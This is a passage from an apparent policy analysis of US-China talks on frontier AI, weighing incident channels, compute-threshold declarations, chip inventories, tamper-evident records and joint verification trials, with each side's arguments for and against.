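| Incident channel | That something has already gone wrong | Agreed in September, not operational in mid-November |
| Exchange of testing methods | How it tests advanced models | Under discussion |
| Joint verification trials | How well monitoring works on test equipment | A proposal from outside experts |
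| Declarations of large runs | The size and timing of each run | Absent from the announced outcomes |
| Records and inspections | How many chips it has, where they are and what they do | Absent from the announced outcomes |

Even the incident channel may fail in a crisis. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, according to The Straits Times. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defense secretary on a line meant for such emergencies, according to Kimmel. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the September agreement as confidence-building rather than arms control because it has no verification or enforcement.

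The channel also gives AI companies no formal role. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes working groups that include industry representatives, where the two sides' record keepers would at least meet.

People who have negotiated with China expect slow progress. Kimmel asked veterans of official US-China dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for AI safety talks. They gave only two better than even odds: nuclear risk, and the use of AI to repair flaws in open-source software. Experts in unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about almost every topic, but they have not had to negotiate a text that both governments would accept. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Asia Society expects a loose set of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building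 measures in the next year or two.

### The arguments in each country

Much of the American support for verification comes from inside the AI companies. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI could soon automate much of AI research and that progress might then outrun human control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP, a Washington think tank, later counted more than 1,300 signatories and recommended using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

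The statement is a call for the ability to slow down, and does not mention a warning treaty. But the two would share much of the same equipment, such as chip inventories and tamper-evident records. Trump has ruled out a slowdown, and Beijing suspects that a slowdown is meant to keep China behind, so both governments might reject the records a warning treaty needs because they could later be used to enforce a slowdown.

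For an American official who cares mainly about staying ahead, the best argument for a warning regime is that it leaves the United States free to build. Washington would give notice of runs that outsiders can already partly guess at, and would learn much more about a rival that publishes less. A supporter who worries about losing control of AI would add that time is scarce, and the Center for American Progress argues that a deal with China could help create more of it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* contends that ordinary inspections and interviews would make secret training runs extremely difficult, which seems too confident about unregistered sites. Public opinion, at least, favours caution. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

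American sceptics answer that Beijing could talk for years while conceding very little. They can point to the 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls it short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A compute threshold avoids that problem because whether a run exceeds 10^26 operations does not depend on intent, but it does not address the fear that China would hide the run.

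Chinese sceptics' best argument is that China would be exposing its weakest industry to the American government, which is trying to restrict that industry. The inspections would also be new to China, where current rules give no independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory during training, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The Chinese government would find it hard to give an international body with American members access that it has not given its own experts.

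Chinese supporters have a good reply to the demand that trust come first. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that an incident mechanism would require both sides only to recognise shared vulnerabilities, not to establish strategic trust first. Dong, also of Tsinghua, comes closer to the methods of a warning regime in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, endorsing tamper-evident records of what AI systems do, so that nobody has to take the developer's word, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. Dong's concern is model safety rather than counting a rival's chips, but the essay shows that the basic technique has a Chinese advocate who does not present it as an American demand.

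A joint trial on borrowed chips would require less of either government than a treaty. China would not have to disclose an inventory or negotiate from a weaker position, and the United States would not have to slow down or reveal any run. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues similarly for sharing testing and safety methods, on the grounds that either country may produce the next advance and China has four years' experience of regulating AI. The trial would not change the leading country's incentives, but it would give both governments a measured detection rate to debate before either committed to a specific figure.
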